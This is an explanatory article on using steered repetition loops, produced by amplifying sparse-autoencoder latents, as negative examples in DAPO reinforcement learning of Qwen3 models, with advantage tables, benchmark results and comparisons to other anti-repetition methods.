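The researchers would do the same for the repetition latents, and then for the latents and the error together. If swapping the latents accounted for almost all of the change, the claim that they carry the loop signal at that layer would be much stronger. If swapping the error mattered as much, the latents would be only part of the explanation, even if steering them reliably started and stopped loops. The swap should cover every token of a repeated passage, because attention can also pick up the signal from earlier positions.

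## Using steered loops as training examples

Steering changes a model's output only while it is applied. To change the model itself, the Qwen team used its repetition latents in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The team found the latents by comparing the same token early and late in natural loops, then amplified them to produce looping answers as examples of what to avoid. It didn't suppress the latents directly in training because benign repetition activates them too.

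### Why ordinary training rarely penalises loops

RL can only discourage text that the model generates during training, and endless loops are rare. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents one from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the code editor Cursor, but describes such failures as uncommon.

*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the training method that the Qwen team built on, sampled 16 answers to each of 512 questions per training step, or 8,192 answers. If, for example, one in every 1,000 answers looped, about eight of these would loop, and 98 percent of the questions would have no looping answers.

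Some training setups also discard the few loops that do occur. *DAPO* tested leaving truncated answers out of the loss, because a truncated answer may be a sound argument that was too long. This raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 30 to 36 percent. But loops often run to the length limit, and a model trained this way learns nothing from those that do.

The Qwen team saw a similar weakness with unwanted switches to Chinese, another rare failure. For Qwen3-1.7B, adding GRPO, the RL method that DAPO modifies, to supervised training lowered the rate of these switches from 0.81 to 0.66 percent with one dataset but left it at 0.68 percent with a smaller one.

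RL also does not reliably remove repetition that is common. *ROSS* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, after RL on mathematics, wrote its boxed final answer at least five times in 84.5 percent of its responses.

### One steered answer in every group

The team first tried steering towards good answers, but steering alone couldn't produce correct solutions to tasks that need precise multi-step reasoning. Steered text can also be less fluent, and a model rewarded for it might learn unnatural patterns. Neither problem matters much for bad examples, because they don't have to be correct and clumsy text does little harm if the model is learning to avoid it.

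DAPO compares several answers to the same question and makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. It limits how much each update can change a token's probability. It also weights every token equally, so longer answers affect the update more than shorter ones.

For each question in a training step, the Qwen team's version works as follows:

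1. The model generates $G-1$ answers normally.
2. It generates one more answer while the researchers amplify a repetition latent at every token.
3. The reward function scores all $G$ answers.
4. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the group's average.
5. DAPO updates the model using the advantages.

The advantage of answer $i$ with score $R_i$ is

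$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If all answers have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. DAPO normally replaces such questions through a step called Dynamic Sampling. The Qwen team switched this step off because it makes training steps longer and their duration harder to control.

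In the original DAPO, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, minus up to one point for excessive length. A loop that reaches the length limit would score −2. The Qwen team mentions removing only Dynamic Sampling, so it probably kept this deduction, but *Qwen-Scope* doesn't define the reward function. The table shows the advantages in a group of 16 with and without the deduction.

| The 15 normal answers | Score of the loop | Advantage of the loop | Advantage of correct answers | Advantage of wrong answers |
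|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | −1 or −2 | −3.87 | +0.26 | none present |
| 8 correct, 7 wrong | −1 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 correct, 7 wrong | −2 | −1.78 | +0.98 | −0.86 |
| All wrong | −1 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| All wrong | −2 | −3.87 | none present | +0.26 |

The steered answer has the strongest effect on easy questions, where the model would otherwise learn nothing from a group of correct answers. Adding it makes the update strongly discourage the loop and slightly reinforce the correct answers. A drawback of the length deduction is that, on questions the model always gets wrong, it leaves the other wrong answers above average, so training slightly reinforces them.

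Weighting every token equally makes the loop count for even more. If the 15 normal answers have 1,000 tokens each and the loop runs to DAPO's limit of 20,480, the loop makes up 58 percent of the group's tokens and gets the same share of the weight. GRPO weights each answer equally, which would give the loop 6 percent. *DAPO* introduced per-token weighting partly because very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words.

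Whether the steered answer loops and gets a low score depends on the steering coefficient and the reward function, because the algorithm doesn't enforce either. If the model gives the correct result before it starts to loop, a reward function that only checks for that result might score the answer as correct, and training would reinforce the loop. Discarding steered answers that don't loop and giving the others a fixed low score would avoid this problem.

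### Fewer loops, with mixed side effects

The team tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each already trained with supervision on example answers. The baseline was plain DAPO in the same setup without the steered answer. During training, the team measured the repeat ratio on about 10,000 held-out prompts, enough to detect even rare loops.

In all three models, the repeat ratio fell sharply early in training and then kept falling to a very low level. Plain DAPO reduced it only modestly. The team reports these results as curves, with no values in the text, so the exact reduction is uncertain, but the difference between the methods was clear in every model.

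The side effects were mixed. The table shows scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Before RL | Plain DAPO | With steered loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | IFEval | 42.29 | 40.10 | 40.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | 71.04 | 70.42 | 68.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | IFEval | 71.98 | 72.29 | 71.25 |
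| Qwen3-1.7B | MGSM | 46.80 | 46.48 | 52.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | MGSM | 70.12 | 70.96 | 72.40 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MGSM | 76.56 | 77.64 | 82.40 |

When trained on steered loops, Qwen3-8B lost 2.08 points on IFEval, compared with 0.62 under plain DAPO. The smallest model lost slightly less with steered loops than under plain DAPO, and the largest lost 0.73 points with steered loops but gained 0.31 under plain DAPO. The team reports a single score for each model and method. On a test of 500 questions, a score near 70 percent has a standard error of about two points, so the losses could be due to chance.

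Training on loops may have lowered the IFEval score by making the model less likely to copy text. Some IFEval prompts tell the model to repeat the request before answering, and this kind of copying activates the repetition latents. If this is the cause, these prompts should account for most of the drop, but *Qwen-Scope* doesn't break the scores down by type of instruction.

MGSM scores were 2.28 to 5.84 points higher than before RL, and 1.44 to 5.88 points higher than with plain DAPO. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't explain the gain. The models may have lost fewer solutions to loops, or the steered answers may have helped them learn from easy questions, as in the first row of the table of advantages. On the other four benchmarks, scores stayed within 1.3 points of their pre-RL values, except for a gain of 2.59 by the smallest model on the translation test Flores.

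The team could have separated these explanations by adding a bad answer that didn't loop, such as a fluent but wrong solution. If MGSM improved just as much, the gain would come from having a low-scoring answer in every group.

### Looping answers from other sources

The experiment compares training with steered loops to training without them. It doesn't compare steered loops with loops obtained in other ways, so it can't show whether the repetition latents were needed. Several other sources are available:

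- Natural loops. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) kept truncated answers in training with a negative reward and found that they guided the model to repeat itself less. For rare loops, researchers could sample many more answers and reuse the loops they found.
- Prompted loops. Researchers could cut a normal answer short, append its last sentence several times and let the model continue. The self-reinforcement effect should keep many of these loops going.
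- Decoding. Beam search can make a model repeat itself without any steering.
- Unrelated latents. The metaphysics latent in Qwen3-1.7B, for example, also caused word loops when strongly amplified.

The most informative comparison would be with loops produced by steering a latent that has no link to natural loops. If those loops were equally useful as training examples, the search for repetition latents would have added nothing to the training method. If the repetition latents worked better, it would suggest that the loops they produce are closer to natural ones. Steering along random directions with a push of the same size would be another useful control.

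Researchers can also penalise repetition in the reward. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) used a repetition score between 0 and 1 and penalised repetition more heavily the earlier it started. This made training a 7-billion-parameter model more stable, judging by its results on mathematics competitions. *DeLoop* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, and penalised repeated actions under GRPO. On a set of coding tasks, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that got stuck fell from 57.3 to 15.0 percent. *DeLoop*'s own method lowered the share to 6.1 percent.

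These loops were common, so they came up constantly in training. A penalty lowers the reward for a rare loop but doesn't make the loop appear more often, as steering does. A penalty also needs a rule that recognises bad repetition. *rStar2-Agent* tried to make correct but repetitive answers less frequent in training, but found on close analysis that undesirable repetition was hard to tell from legitimate reasoning. With steered loops, researchers need no such rule if the reward function already gives looping answers a low score.

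A fair test would start every run from the same model and try every combination of reward, with or without a repetition penalty, and group, with a steered loop, a loop from another source, or no added loop. Comparing the runs would show how much of the improvement came from the additional loops and how much from using the latent to produce them.

### What the latent has to do

A latent can be used to create bad training examples if amplifying it produces loops, even if it doesn't explain natural loops. To explain natural loops, a latent has to be active in them, and the model has to depend on its contribution. For training, it doesn't matter if the latent merely promotes one word, if the autoencoder's reconstruction error carries most of the natural signal, or if steering produces activations that never occur in ordinary text.

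The training's success is therefore weak evidence about what causes natural loops. That success also doesn't depend on the cause, so the objections to the causal claims don't weaken the result.

Steered loops have to teach the model something that carries over to unsteered text. The algorithm uses steering only to generate the answer, so the update presumably lowers the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the answer's tokens. If steering makes the model write "period" where it would otherwise never use the word, making that first "period" less likely has little value. After several copies, however, the unsteered model would also tend to continue the loop, so making the next copy less likely teaches it to leave a loop that has already begun. This could also shorten natural loops, even if they start for different reasons.

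This effect probably varies along the loop. When a token has probability $p$, a small increase in its logit raises its log probability by $1-p$ times that increase, and the training push on the token scales with the same factor. The factor is 0.4 for a token with probability 0.6, but only 0.001 deep in a loop, where the probability may be 0.999. The push on each token would be strongest in the early repetitions, while it is still uncertain that the loop will continue, so answers that slide gradually into a loop may be better training examples than ones in which strong steering forces a run of one word from the start.

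*Qwen-Scope* doesn't report the coefficient, group size, or layer used in this experiment. It also doesn't sort the steered loops by period. If most were one-word loops, training might have reduced those more than sentence loops, and a single repeat ratio would not show the difference.

### Latents that fall during ordinary training

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that ordinary RL can also weaken latents linked to broken text. They trained one SAE on activations pooled from a model before RL and from its checkpoints during RL. Each latent therefore had the same direction throughout, so they could measure how its average activation changed.

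In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the latents that fell strongly included ones active on malformed characters, stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, leaked code and runaway newlines. Nobody steered the model, and the reward checked only whether the answer was correct and in the required format.

Of these patterns, only runaway newlines are a loop, at the token level. The finding appears in one sentence of the paper's appendix, without figures. In the instruction-tuned model that the study mainly analysed, the latents that fell had more to do with wordy connecting phrases and heavy formatting. That model's SAE left about half of the variance in activations unexplained.

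The result doesn't contradict the Qwen team's argument that ordinary RL misses rare failures. A base model probably derails more often than one that has already had supervised training, so RL would have more failures to penalize. This is a guess, because Du and colleagues don't report how often the base model derailed.

The same kind of measurement would help explain what the Qwen training changed. Researchers could compare how strongly the repetition latents activate before and after training, using the same texts each time, first on loops and then on passages the model copies on request. If the latents stayed active on loops but the model stopped continuing the loops, training would have changed how later layers respond to the signal. If activation fell on both loops and requested copying, the model might have become worse at benign repetition.
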